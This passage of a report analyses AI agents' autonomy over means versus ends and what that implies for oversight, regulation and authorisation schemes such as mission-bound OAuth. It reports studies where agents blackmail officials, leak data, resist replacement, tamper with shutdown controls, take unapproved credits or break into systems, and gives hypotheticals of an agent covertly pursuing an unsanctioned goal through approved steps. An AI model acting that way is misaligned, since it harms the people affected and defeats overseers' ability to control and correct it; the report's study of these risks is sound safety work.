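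One can reasonably argue that she must at least be able to see the goal, because nobody can recognise unexpected performance without knowing what to expect, and it would be hard to understand a system's limitations without knowing its goal. This argument works well for the intended purpose, which the provider has to describe in the instructions for use. It works less well for the objective, because even the provider may be unable to state a learned objective.

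Article 14 less clearly includes a right to change the system's goal. "Intervene" might cover it, but a provider could plausibly comply with controls that only reverse outputs and stop the system. The OECD was a little more explicit in 2024, when it recommended that people be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaves in undesired ways. Repair could include correcting the system's goal.

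If "level of autonomy" has the same meaning in Article 14 as in Recital 12, the hospital's system has the same level whether the hospital chose the ranking criteria or the system did. The source of the criteria could still affect how much oversight the system needs, because Article 14 also mentions risk and context. A regulator could reasonably decide that a system choosing its own criteria poses a greater risk to applicants.

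These duties might not apply to Agent B at all. The Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk by their intended purpose. If B decides that the best use of its budget is to hire a tutor for local children, it may start ranking applicants even though its provider never intended it for recruitment. The Act covers a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, but here the system chose the use, and it isn't clear who would take on the provider's duties.

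In its 2021 draft, the Council proposed treating general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so that selling or using one would not trigger the Act's requirements. A year later, it instead proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to them.

None of the duties in Article 14 apply yet. The definition of an AI system has applied since 2 February 2025, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

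### Singapore's framework for agents

The AI Act covers systems from spam filters to chatbots, whereas Singapore has a voluntary framework specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to choose suitable uses for agents, limit their autonomy and access to tools and data, and define significant checkpoints at which a person must approve the next step.

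Under this framework, an organisation can limit an agent's autonomy by making it follow a set procedure instead of planning its own workflow. Like the EU's definition, this limit concerns means. The organisation controls the end indirectly, by choosing what to use the agent for.

For Agent A, "writing market reports" would be a suitable use, and the organisation could list the databases that A may search. "Spending money on whatever seems worthwhile" barely specifies a use, so an organisation that followed the advice would probably narrow it before deploying Agent B, perhaps to grants for local charities. Narrowing the use would restrict B's choice of ends more directly than anything in Article 14.

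Once B is running, the checkpoints apply mainly to its actions. Under an ordinary checkpoint, a supervisor might see only a request to pay €200 to hire a village hall. She can refuse the payment, but she may have to ask what the hall is for. Some researchers propose that people approve an agent's goals separately.

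## Experiments that vary who sets the agent's goal

A person who approves an agent's goals needs a way to check that the agent is still pursuing them. An agent's account of its goal may be wrong, so researchers mostly study what agents do. Some have given agents a goal and then put them in situations that conflicted with it, or pressed them to abandon it over a long run. Others have left agents running with no task.

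### A goal the company no longer shares

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues placed models from several developers in a fictional company, where each model could send emails on its own and read sensitive information. In some runs, the company's new direction conflicted with the goal it had given the model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models from every developer sometimes responded maliciously, for example by blackmailing officials or leaking confidential material to competitors. Models could also behave this way when threatened with replacement. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes many of the agents as defending their earlier goal against both the company and a possible replacement.

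Lynch and colleagues also tested the goal conflict and the threat of replacement separately. Either could lead to harmful behaviour such as blackmail. When they removed both, such behaviour almost disappeared.

Suppose a transport company tells an agent to expand cheap rail travel. The agent then reads that a new manager plans to sell the railway and replace the agent, and it threatens to reveal his secrets. The threat is a means to the end the company chose, and staying in operation is a subgoal, because the agent can't expand rail travel if it is switched off. An agent can therefore behave very badly without any autonomy over ends.

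But the company no longer wants to expand rail travel. By Castelfranchi's definition, an agent adopts someone's goal only while it believes that person still has the goal. An agent that knowingly defends a goal its principal has given up is deciding for itself what to pursue, which is a form of autonomy over ends. But the agent could instead be following its last instruction, if nobody has told it to stop.

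The agent's response to the threat of replacement is even harder to interpret when the company's goals haven't changed. The agent might send the same threatening email because it values staying in operation for its own sake, because it wants to finish its work, or because it is continuing a familiar kind of story about a machine that faces shutdown.

### Making a shortcut more or less useful

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied how much an agent needed a shortcut, but people set the goal in every run. In one task, the agent has to finish some analyses before a virtual machine shuts down. It can request an extension through the official tool or interfere with the shutdown controls. In another, it has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and it can ask for more money or take credits from another team without approval.

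The researchers ran ten models on seven tasks, each in eight versions, three times per version. The rules prohibited the shortcut in most versions. The agents took a shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. When the researchers blocked the official route, so that only the shortcut would work, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points over the matched baseline. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

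An agent that valued staying in operation for its own sake would have a reason to disable the shutdown controls even when it could finish its work without disabling them. The increase in the blocked version suggests that the agents mostly took shortcuts as a means to the assigned end. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues are more cautious and label the action without attributing a cause to it.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also adopted harmful subgoals for an assigned task. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

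### How to measure goal drift

An agent can also depart from its goal gradually. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this *goal drift* and measure it in a simulation where an agent manages stock investments for a fictional firm, Apex Capital. The system prompt, the standing instructions the agent receives before it starts, sets its goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step represents one quarter.

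The agent faces no pressure in a baseline run. In a pressured run, it reads news about more successful competitors, complaints from stakeholders and unrelated technical questions. If it starts to drift from its goal, it also reads articles that praise the change. None of these messages directly tells it to change its goal.

The score compares the two runs. If φ is the money the agent invests in stocks that fit its assigned goal, divided by all the money it could have invested, then

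drift through actions = max(0, φ(baseline) − φ(pressured))

An agent that puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure therefore scores 0.2.

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds per evaluation. With an ordinary prompt, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A prompt that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift.

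They also tested whether a means can turn into an end. In this version, the agent first pursues profit as a subgoal, for example until the fund reaches a certain size, and must then notice that it has succeeded and return to reducing emissions. It should also sell the stocks it bought for profit. If ψ is the share of its final portfolio still in those stocks, then

drift through inaction = max(0, ψ(test) − ψ(baseline))

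GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its actions across 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few stocks it should have sold. The agents were generally more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy them.

Another experiment by Arike and colleagues suggests that an agent can fail to return to its original goal without having adopted the subgoal as an end. They replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, and the more nonsense an agent had in its history, the more it drifted, apparently because it was simply continuing the pattern. An agent that produced only nonsense would get the maximum drift score without having adopted any new goal. They consider the result only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

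The agents' accounts of their goals were more consistent with a real change. At the end of some runs, the researchers asked each agent what goal it was following, and the models that drifted most were the most likely to state the wrong one. They may have adopted a new goal, or they may have been describing what they had just been doing.

### Drift in newer models

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models and a different score:

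drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total budget

This formula distinguishes an agent that does nothing from one that works towards the competing goal. Suppose an agent has to minimise emissions, and puts its whole budget into low-emission stocks in the baseline run:

| What the agent does with its budget | Arike and colleagues' score for actions | Menon and colleagues' score |
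|---|---|---|
| Buys only low-emission stocks | 0 | 0 |
| Buys low-emission stocks with half and leaves the rest unspent | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Leaves everything unspent | 1 | 0.5 |
| Buys only high-emission stocks | 1 | 1 |

Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment with ten seeds and the stronger kind of prompt. Under pressure alone, GPT-4o mini drifted, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, barely drifted over 30 steps.

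The newer models did worse when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted from the assigned goal. Several continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. An agent that picks up another agent's mistake from the record of earlier steps is not following its instructions, but it isn't obviously pursuing an end of its own either.

Two of the tests change who sets the goal, or when. In one, the system prompt tells the agent to maximise profit, and a user's message then tells it to minimise emissions, much as a customer's request might conflict with the instructions of the company that deployed the agent. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user. Who sets a goal can therefore change an agent's behaviour, but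 models differ in whose goal they put first.

In the other test, an agent pursues profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrite its system prompt to assign an emissions goal instead, without sending a message to announce the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. Menon and colleagues suggest that these two agents may have missed the new prompt, or may have deliberately ignored it because of what they had done before. Only the second would be autonomy over ends, but the trades can't show which happened because they would be the same in both cases.

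Results also depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent's assigned goal is to treat insured patients before uninsured ones, but it faces pressure to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models returned to the assigned goal more readily there than in the trading simulation, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. These experiments used only five seeds.

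### Trained values against written instructions

Training is another possible source of goals. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a series of 12 programming requests and a rule to follow. The rule favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. In some runs, the code contained comments in favour of the other value. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with ten runs per experiment.

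When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, and by the ninth request it did so in every run. It drifted far less when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, gave up privacy in response to comments that the data would be more useful without it.

Saebo and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to values the models learned in training. If so, GPT-5 mini, like Molina's law-abiding car, was following its developer instead of the person who wrote the rule.

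The comments also make the results harder to interpret. They ranged from friendly tips to a "mandatory privacy compliance notice" that mentioned outside auditors and legal risks. A human programmer who read that notice might reasonably think the earlier rule was out of date. The rules also restricted how the agents wrote the software, while the requests determined what they had to build. An agent that added an extra security check was still building the requested feature, so much of what the researchers call goal drift in this experiment is disobedience about means.

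### Agents with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each without a task. The agent's prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each agent worked in ten cycles, and its final response in each cycle became a note to itself for the next. It could also store notes and send messages to a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply.

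Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some agents carried out projects, some ran experiments on themselves, and some wrote philosophy about their own nature:

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **o3** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Grok 4** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

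One o3 agent studied how ants use scent trails to find good routes. It then designed an algorithm with "negative pheromones" that mark routes to avoid, wrote a program to test the idea, and found four bugs by reading through the code. A Gemini agent wrongly predicted what it would do first in its next cycle.

The o3 agent chose ants as its subject, but its general end came from the prompt, which described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose what to explore. The agent then set itself the objective of building a knowledge base "through continuous exploration", repeating the prompt's words. Agent A would have about the same freedom if its user asked for a report on anything interesting.

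GPT-5 always started projects and Claude Opus 4.1 always turned to philosophy, even though both received the same prompt, so the difference probably comes from training. Szeider considers training on human writing the most plausible explanation for the behaviour in general. Three runs per model are too few to establish a fixed tendency. Szeider used settings that make a model's output less random, which may have made the runs more alike, although Grok 4 varied even at the lowest setting.

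Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave agents more to do in *Is this machine playing?* They put 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, for 30 hours each. One agent spelled its name in cubes, bowled with the rock, threw the ring into the sea and then built a heart in its memory. Another spent most of its time making pictures and never climbed onto a raised platform.

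Each agent started with the same island and the same instructions, so those alone don't determine which activities it will choose. But the setup did encourage activity, because a file described the agent as curious and easily bored, and the software automatically told it to continue whenever it stopped. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without the file and with a shorter prompt. Even this doesn't remove every cue, since an island full of blocks encourages building.

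Agents in an office are much less active. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten models simulated public-service records, such as a hospital's staffing tables or proposals for a city budget. Some of the files contained problems that needed attention. Nothing in the environment changed unless the agent changed it, so an agent couldn't be responding to a new email or a deadline. Only the instructions differed:

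| Instruction | Runs | Read the records | Produced something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three open prompts, such as "Do what you want." | 1,800 | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." | 540 | 90% | 19% |
| Write a short summary of the files | 600 | 50.0% | 86.0% |

"Produced something" means the agent made something, such as a document, or gave itself a task. The middle row covers nine models because the provider had stopped offering the tenth.

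Without an explicit task, most agents read the files, often several times, and then did nothing with them. Models differed greatly. Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of its runs with open prompts, but the output was only filler text in more than half of those runs. Gemma-3-12B produced nothing.

This inactivity doesn't show that the agents lacked ends of their own. In about a third of the runs with open prompts, the agent said it needed an instruction but had no way to ask for one, so the researchers had to record a request for help as inaction. Kozachek and Srivastava say they make no claims about the agents' intentions.

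Prompts can also discourage self-directed work. *OpenLife* (2026) ran six agents for a long period on software whose default prompt told them they had "no independent goals". The agents started very little by themselves. Changes to the setup increased their activity, but it didn't become self-sustaining. Other possible explanations for the low activity were that the software was poorly suited to sustained self-directed work and that the agents had almost no way to earn money. An agent's idleness is hard to interpret when its prompt denies it any goals, just as it is hard to tell whether an agent chose to explore when its prompt told it to.

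### Role-play and prompt cues

A language model can write a blackmailer's dialogue without having any wish to blackmail someone. When a researcher tells it that its job is under threat and reveals an executive's secret, it may recognise the plot and continue it in the expected way. Likewise, a model told that it is a free and autonomous agent may write the way such agents do in fiction. If so, these experiments show what kind of story the model is continuing, but very little about its ends.

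There is good evidence for this view. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that studies of shutdown resistance reported high rates of sabotage, but that later work attributed much of it to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to the prompt. They also describe a study by Hopman and colleagues in which agents rarely schemed in realistic settings, but phrases that encouraged agency had a large effect. Models may also suspect they are being tested, and Menon and colleagues found signs of this in some of their agents' transcripts.

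One reply is to make the experiments less dramatic. *Instrumental Choices* uses ordinary office problems, states the rules in most versions and never suggests the shortcut in the prompt. It scores what happened to the files and controls, regardless of the reasons the agent gave. The agents still broke rules occasionally, so dramatic prompts can't fully explain the behavior. But the low rate supports the view that more dramatic experiments exaggerate the problem.

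A second reply is that role-play can do real damage, since a blackmail letter sent at a real company harms its victim even if the agent sent it because the situation resembled a thriller. This is a good reason to treat the experiments as evidence of danger, but it doesn't help to identify the agent's end. An agent acting out a role and an agent whose end is to keep its job could send identical letters, and a different prompt might stop only the role-playing agent.

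As with an agent's built-in motives, asking how much of the end a prompt determines is more useful than asking whether the prompt had any influence. The prompt "Do what you want" determines very little, while a description of the agent as an explorer determines more. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), which describes an agent that sets its own tasks, is similarly cautious and says that such agents *appear* to choose their own goals.

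### What behaviour can reveal about an end

An agent's behaviour is better evidence about how one of its goals serves another than about where its highest goal came from. If an agent stops trying to gain computing power as soon as it has enough for its task, that was probably a subgoal. If it keeps trying to gain more after finishing the task, it may have adopted a new end, or it may just be repeating itself. Researchers can partly separate these possibilities by changing the situation so that repetition and the suspected end would lead to different actions.

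The source of an end is harder to find in this way, and none of these experiments isolates it. Kozachek and Srivastava's agents produced far more when given an explicit task, but that task was to write a file, and the study's measure of production includes written files. Menon and colleagues changed the content of the goal along with its source.

A more direct experiment would let one agent choose a project and then assign the same project to a second copy of that agent with the same tools. If both copies worked equally long, took the same risks and gave up at the same point, nobody could tell from their work which one had chosen the project. If the first copy gave up sooner or resisted interruption more, the source of the goal would have affected its behavior.

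## What the separation changes for oversight

An overseer might need to know the source of an agent's goal, even if the source made no difference to the agent's behaviour, so that she knows whom to ask about the goal and who can change it. The table below compares how the main frameworks treat this information. The entries are this report's interpretation, and the frameworks' designers might dispute some of them.

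The last column concerns the two test cases. Agent A is assigned a subject and writes a report on it without supervision, while Agent B chooses its own project but needs approval for every action. A framework separates them for the right reason if their grades differ because B chose its own end.

| Framework | What the levels measure | Who sets the end | Who specifies it | Who chooses subgoals | Does B's choice of end separate it from A? |
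|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Molina** | How much of a requested task the system does alone | User | Not recorded | Increasingly the system | No, only its need for approval does |
| **Ten levels of automation** | How a person and a computer share decisions | Person, though a level 10 computer may decline a job | Not recorded | Increasingly the computer | No, only its need for approval does |
| **Driving automation (J3016)** | Who performs the driving task | User or dispatcher, outside the levels | User, by giving an address | Driver or system for manoeuvres; routes fall outside the levels | No, only supervision does |
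| **ALFUS** | Mission, environment and independence from people | Operator, by definition | Not recorded | Increasingly the system | No, only supervision does |
| **Luck and d'Inverno** | Whether an agent can generate goals | Another party, or the agent if it is autonomous | Not recorded | Not recorded | Yes |
| **Falcone and Castelfranchi** | Which choices a client delegates | Client, or the agent if it has goal autonomy | Not recorded separately | The agent, if it has planning autonomy | Yes |
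| **Morris and colleagues** | How a person and an AI share the work | Unclear at the top levels | Not recorded | Increasingly the AI | No, and A's own level is uncertain |
| **Feng and colleagues** | How involved the user is | User, by definition | User at Levels 1 and 2, agent from Level 4 | Increasingly the agent | No |
| **Mitchell and colleagues** | How much of a program the model controls | User | Not recorded | The model, from the multi-step level | No, and the two may rank equally |
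| **Zheng and colleagues (permission)** | What an organisation lets an agent do | People up to A4, possibly the agent at A5 | People up to A4 | The agent, from A3 | No, though A would rise above A4 if it had permission to pick its subject |
| **Kasirzadeh and Gabriel** | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality | Not recorded, except perhaps at GC.5 | The agent at GC.5 | The agent, from GC.3 | No, only supervision does |
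| **Presgraves (goal formation)** | How far a system forms its own goals | Others up to Level 3, the system from Level 4 | Not recorded | Increasingly the system | Yes |
| **Epoch AI** | How much of a research task AI does | Not recorded by the levels | Not recorded | AI, from AL4 | Only in separate ratings for deciding what to work on |
| **EU AI Act** | Whether a system has some independence of action | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | No, both simply count as AI systems |

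Three of these frameworks clearly separate the two agents because of B's end. Most of the others place B below A because a person approves B's actions.

### The argument for reporting the two separately

The argument that overseers need to know about both kinds of autonomy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An overseer can approve or refuse only what someone shows her.
2. An agent's actions often don't show what end they serve.
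3. Freedom over means and freedom over ends call for different checks.
4. A single level can therefore lead her to use the wrong checks.

A user can approve only what she sees, and users often see less than their role suggests. A Level 4 user on Feng and colleagues' scale can list beforehand the kinds of action she wants to approve, such as logging in to a website. For anything else, she depends on the agent to recognise which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. A Level 5 user has activity logs and an off switch. Neither user sees the agent's goal unless someone has written it down. The Level 4 user could refuse every request that comes without a reason, but she would then be asking for the goal one action at a time.

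An agent's actions often don't reveal its end because many ends require the same actions. An agent that orders forty folding chairs could be planning a wedding, a chess tournament or a political rally. Later orders will narrow the possibilities, so *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* recommends judging whole episodes of behaviour instead of isolated actions. It warns that a system can be correct at each step and still drift outside what its principal authorised. But an overseer may not recognise the pattern until she has already paid for other parts of the event, such as the hall and the band.

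If the two freedoms call for different checks, a single level can easily misdirect oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend matching the strength of oversight to an agent's independence. They suggest that agents at A.1 may need only periodic review, because their actions are predictable and tightly constrained, while agents at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override them. Agent B is closest to A.1, but nobody can predict what it will choose to spend money on next month. A company that relied on the autonomy grade alone would monitor A continuously and review B only periodically, even though B decides what the company's money is for. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would also consult their other three grades, but none of those clearly records who chose the goal.

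*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) mixes up the two kinds of autonomy. Citing Totschnig, it describes autonomy in philosophy as the ability to decide one's own goal, and infers that autonomy in AI involves the absence of direct, real-time human intervention. Agent B is a counterexample, because it decides its own goal while a person intervenes constantly. If an organisation worried about B's goals and added more of the same intervention, B's supervisor would check the receipts more closely but still not review the goals.

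Reporting an agent's autonomy as a single level can misdirect oversight, but the argument doesn't show how often this happens. Researchers could find out by giving some supervisors only a single level for each agent, giving others the same level plus a line on who set the goal, and comparing the problems each group catches. That line might read "goal set by the user; agent may not change it", so separate reporting doesn't require a second five-level scale.

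### Checks on means and checks on ends

Some familiar checks limit what an agent does in pursuit of a goal, and others limit the goal itself:

| Check | Autonomy it limits | For Agent A | For Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits on actions** | Means | It may contact at most ten people | It may spend at most €500 a day |
| **Permissions** | Means | It may search three databases | It may use one payment card |
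| **Monitoring** | Means | An alert if it tries to log in anywhere else | An alert if it pays the same person repeatedly |
| **Written mandate** | Ends | "A report on local rents for the housing team" | "Projects that benefit this street" |
| **Approval of new goals** | Ends | Only if it wants to change the subject | For every project |
| **Expiry date** | Ends | On delivery of the report | After three months, unless someone renews the mandate |
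| **Power to change the goal** | Ends | Its user has it | The owner of the budget has it |

Checks on means can work without any knowledge of the goal. A €500 limit stops a €600 payment whatever the money is for. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) divides checks on means into two scales, one for how much approval and review an agent needs and one for how far its actions reach. The paper treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. Careful approval does not make a sent email reversible, so an organisation may want to restrict irreversible actions directly.

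A mandate states what an agent may do on someone's behalf, and that person can withdraw it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* distinguishes withdrawing a mandate from shutting an agent down. If a vendor runs an agent for a customer, the customer can end its authority to act for her, while the vendor can stop the program. Shutting an agent down is a crude way to control its ends, because it stops the good projects along with the bad one, and the agent may return to the same goal when someone restarts it.

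Expiry dates are useful because a goal can outlast the reason for it. An agent that collects coats for a winter shelter may still be collecting them in June. Overseers also need to test whether they can change an agent's goal, because two of the agents in Menon and colleagues' trading experiment kept pursuing profit after the researchers rewrote their instructions.

Approving goals could also reduce a supervisor's work. Suppose Agent B makes 200 payments across four projects, and its supervisor has to approve each one. Feng and colleagues worry that people in this position will start approving things without thinking. If she approved the four projects and set a daily spending limit instead, she would have time to read each proposal properly. She might miss a bad payment below the limit, so this makes sense only where small mistakes do little harm.

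Zheng and colleagues' A4 is a more permissive version of this arrangement, because nobody approves individual actions, even those that may be irreversible. That makes it very important to get the goal right.

The two groups of checks overlap somewhat. A budget also limits ends, because an agent with €500 a day cannot found a hospital, and a mandate can forbid particular means. But an overseer who uses only one group will miss some problems that the other would catch.

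### A bad goal with acceptable actions, and the reverse

A residents' association gives an agent €1,000 to spend on whatever would benefit the street, and the treasurer must approve each of its actions. The agent decides that the street would benefit from a different chairwoman. It asks to buy copies of the last five years' accounts and emails a reminder to members who missed the last three meetings. It then books a larger hall for the annual meeting, on a Tuesday, when the chairwoman works late, and orders a printed guide to the association's voting rules.

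The treasurer approves all four requests, each of which is reasonable by itself. The agent stays within its budget and breaks no rule, so spending limits would not stop it. The log would show four authorised actions. Yet the members never agreed to let a program use their money to remove an officer. If the agent had needed approval for new goals and described this one honestly, the treasurer would have read "replace the chairwoman" before the first purchase.

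Suppose a council's housing team asks Agent A for a report on local rents. The goal is unobjectionable, but to get the figures, the agent logs in to a letting agency's system with a password it found in an old email. It then writes to 3,000 tenants in the council's name to ask what rent they pay.

A mandate wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent was still working on the report its user wanted. Permissions that kept it out of the agency's system would have stopped the first action, and a limit on how many people it could contact would have stopped the second. In a real case of the same problem, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while working on an assigned test.

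Most of the scales in the table would rank the report-writer above the association's agent. This ranking is a useful warning about the password and the letters, but it gives the treasurer no reason to worry about the chairwoman.

### Four objections

One objection is that the line between ends and means is too blurred to report. If a council tells an agent to make the town safer and the agent campaigns for a curfew, the agent may have chosen a means or replaced the end. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put generating goals and interpreting vague ones in the same grade, which suggests the two are hard to separate in practice.

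This is a good objection to a report with only two entries, but adding a third, for who specifies the goal, answers much of it. The agent could then ask for approval whenever its principal might reasonably object to its interpretation of the goal. For example, a council can decide in a few seconds whether to accept "fewer road accidents" as the meaning of "safer".

Some evidence suggests that users would welcome this. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some people hesitated to give agents instructions because they weren't sure how much the agents would do. Somebody would still have to decide which interpretations are important enough to ask about, because an agent that asked about all of them would be exhausting. But overseers face the same difficulty in deciding which actions are consequential, and that doesn't make approving actions pointless.

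The second, more serious objection is that nobody can reliably read a trained system's goals, so an entry for "who sets the end" might record something that no one knows. The experiments on goal drift show that the same behaviour can fit more than one goal.

However, the entry can record an arrangement without describing the agent's internal state. An employment contract defines an employee's job, and it is useful even though employers cannot read minds. Similarly, the entry could specify which end the principal assigned and whether the agent may change it. An overseer could then compare the agent's behaviour with the entry.

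The objection still limits what such a record can achieve. The association's agent could have described its goal as "improve turnout at the annual meeting", and the treasurer would probably have approved. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, warns that writing a requirement into an authorisation system does not guarantee protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it. A mandate shows which end an agent is permitted to pursue, but the agent may be pursuing a different one, so an overseer also needs limits on its actions.

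Those limits suggest a simpler policy of controlling an agent's actions, whatever it is trying to achieve. This may be enough, since an agent can harm people only through what it does. That reasoning is nearly right for an undersea arm, and Mitchell and colleagues' case against full autonomy also depends mostly on what agents can do. Software can even check for harmful combinations of actions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents, which tracks an agent's history and budget during a session and rejects prohibited combinations.

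If overseers control only an agent's actions, somebody has to decide what to prohibit, and no sensible rule would forbid an agent to buy old accounts, send reminders and book a hall. This approach also fails to address waste. If Agent B spends a hospital's money on an excellent concert, every payment may be harmless in itself, but the patients have still lost the money. Controlling actions would be enough if overseers could recognise every bad series of actions in time. The less able they are to do that, the more they need to know the agent's goal.

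Finally, as with built-in motivations, it is more useful to ask how much of an agent's end the developer determined than to attribute every end to the developer because they built the process that selects it. The second approach would leave nothing separate to report. In line with *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, an overseer can also ask the more practical question of who has the authority to change the goal today. For the association's agent, that is the association, and the developer probably couldn't tell the treasurer why the agent wanted a larger hall.

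This answer works against the objection, but the source of a goal still matters. The association could have withdrawn its agent's mandate at any time, but it didn't because nobody knew that the agent had chosen a goal the members would reject.

### What authorisation schemes record

Engineers are already designing systems that record what agents may do. Many of their proposals build on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to her account on another service without sharing her password. If she lets a calendar app read her email, for example, the app receives an *access token*, a digital pass for particular resources.

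*AI Identity* (2026) explains that if developers use OAuth unchanged, an agent may reuse its user's token, which makes it hard to tell which of them acted. An *on-behalf-of* token solves this by naming the user and the agent separately. Kumar's *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (2026) adds steps for identifying an agent, obtaining the user's consent and passing on a reduced share of the agent's authority. It defines no new token fields, so it doesn't add one for a goal. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS and OpenAI, also recommend applying existing standards instead of writing new protocols in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026).

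An organisation may also need to withdraw authority that several parties have granted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a scheme that lets someone cut one link in a network of delegation. A shared agent stays available as long as another, independent link is valid. If two departments use the same agent, one can therefore withdraw its authority without stopping the other's work.

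Payment schemes tie authority to single purchases. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), users of Google's Agent Payments Protocol authorise a transaction with a signed mandate bound to its contents. The paper proposes a further check against an organisation's own record of how much each agent or employee may spend. *Mandato* (2026) combines signed mandates with a linked record of what the agent did, although its evaluation is only planned so far. These methods could prove that the treasurer agreed to pay for a hall, but she wouldn't learn from that proof what the meeting was meant to achieve.

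Shajari's system controls means in unusual detail, by letting an agent's authority shrink or grow while it works. Suppose a trading agent places a large order in a queue. Before the order goes through, the market becomes more volatile than it was in the tests that justified the agent's trading limit, so the system lowers the limit. It then rejects the order, because the order was authorised under an earlier version of the agent's authority. Shajari has tested this only with a simulated broker. The system governs permissions, resources, limits, autonomy, delegation, approvals, environments and obligations. Goals aren't listed, though a company could perhaps write one in as an obligation.

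Two proposals do record the task. In *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, McGuinness (2026) argues that OAuth keeps no lasting record connecting an agent's tokens to the one task its user approved, so the approval is disconnected from what the agent does later. McGuinness proposes a *mission*, a structured record of the task that a person approves. McGuinness's blog post *Mission-Bound OAuth* compares a mission to a power of attorney.

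The difference matters most when an agent runs for a long time. The agent that collects coats could renew an ordinary token every hour without anyone asking whether the shelter still needs them. Under McGuinness's proposal, the system checks the mission at each renewal. If someone has suspended or revoked the mission, the agent gets no further authority, even if its credentials haven't expired.

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) makes missions optional. The agent describes in ordinary language what it intends to do, and a person approves the mission through a server that represents her. In an earlier draft, *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026), the approving authority also adds to the agent's proposal. When the agent later requests access, the server gives the mission, the agent's history and its justification to whoever decides. Users can question the agent before they consent. Hardt's and McGuinness's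 proposals are both Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that expire after six months, so neither is an established standard.

With a mission, the treasurer would have had a better chance of catching the plan against the chairwoman. The treasurer could have refused the plan if the agent had proposed it openly. If the agent had instead proposed to improve turnout, a request to hold the meeting while the chairwoman was at work might have looked odd given that aim.

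Missions have weaknesses too. The decision-maker in AAuth can be another AI, so approval doesn't always mean that a person looked at the request. McGuinness's proposal uses cryptographic hashes to show that nobody has altered a mission. But *The Mission Model*, another post on the same blog, acknowledges that hashes can't prove that a screen displayed the mission accurately or that a person understood it.

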